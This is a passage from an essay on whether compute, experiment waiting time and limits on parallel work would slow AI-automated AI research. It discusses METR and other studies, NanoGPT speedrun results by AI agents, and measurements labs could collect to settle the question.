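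The calculation counts only total experimental compute, so it treats a thousand short runs the same as a few long ones that use the same number of GPU-hours. Waiting could change the result in either direction. If research comes to depend on long serial chains, the gain from each extra point would shrink as thinking time approached zero. Better forecasts would have the opposite effect. For a project made entirely of dependent steps, with machines to spare, raising decision accuracy from 80% to 83% would raise the single-chain ceiling by almost 18%. The effect on the whole lab would be smaller because only part of research is like that.

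In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's writers list possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments (METR, 2026). They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence on compute mixed. In their illustration, which leaves out bottlenecks, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. At that pace, as much progress would happen during a three-month training run as now happens in two and a half years. Such a pace seems hard to sustain without much shorter runs or improvements that don't need a new large model.

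### Measurements that would help

Labs could answer much of this from their own records. Their job-scheduling software logs when each job joined the queue, started and finished. If jobs spend longer in the queue than running, the lab is short of compute. A full cluster alone is weak evidence of a shortage, because a lab can always fill spare machines with runs it hardly cares about. It would be more useful to know which runs the lab would cancel first if it lost a tenth of its machines, since the value of those runs is a good estimate of U.

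Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To separate the effect of waiting from that of compute, one could also ask how much more progress they would make if every run finished in half the time but used the same number of GPU-hours. Managers who gave a much higher answer to this question than to the one about twice the compute would be good candidates for speculation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow progress, which could provide similar information.

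Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same fixed period. This would directly measure the ceiling on parallel work. Fixing the period matters because discoveries get harder as a project goes on, and a longer test would mix that effect with the effect of adding agents. Researchers could also repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much the ceiling changes.

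The two extreme cases would be easy to tell apart by going from 16 agents with a GPU each to 256. If every improvement depended on the one before and had two possible results, the pace would double, from about four steps per round to eight, without any forecasts. If the improvements were independent, the pace would go up 16 times until the agents ran out of ideas.

Recent speedrun results come close to testing this but vary other things. The speedrun suits such tests because, as METR (2026) points out, it has a public history of human contributions to compare with, and four recent records were credited to AI agents by April 2026. In July, METR compared what humans and agents achieve for a given amount of money, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour (METR, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues found that agents made their first improvements cheaply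 but improved little after a few thousand dollars per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in total, and notes that METR hadn't tested the newest models.

If agents stop improving because they have no more good ideas, neither more agents nor more speculation would help. But the evidence that they stop improving is thin, because the agents' spending curve comes from a single run. Newer models may well get further.

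Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 frontier models on a version of the contest about optimizers. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting score and the target over 8.7 days. Its 24-hour score works out to about 41% of the gap, so it made about as much progress in the following week as on the first day. The paper compares models, so it doesn't show what several agents working together would have done in the first 24 hours.

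The speedrun also has a drawback for studying waiting, because its runs take only about three minutes and an agent may spend longer thinking than waiting for results. Researchers could easily fix this by withholding each result for an hour. A single eight-GPU machine could then do about 20 runs before the first result came back, like a lab with 20 machines and longer experiments. One group of agents could use those runs for unrelated ideas, and another could use them to work ahead on its best idea. Comparing the groups after the same number of hours would show which used the machine better.
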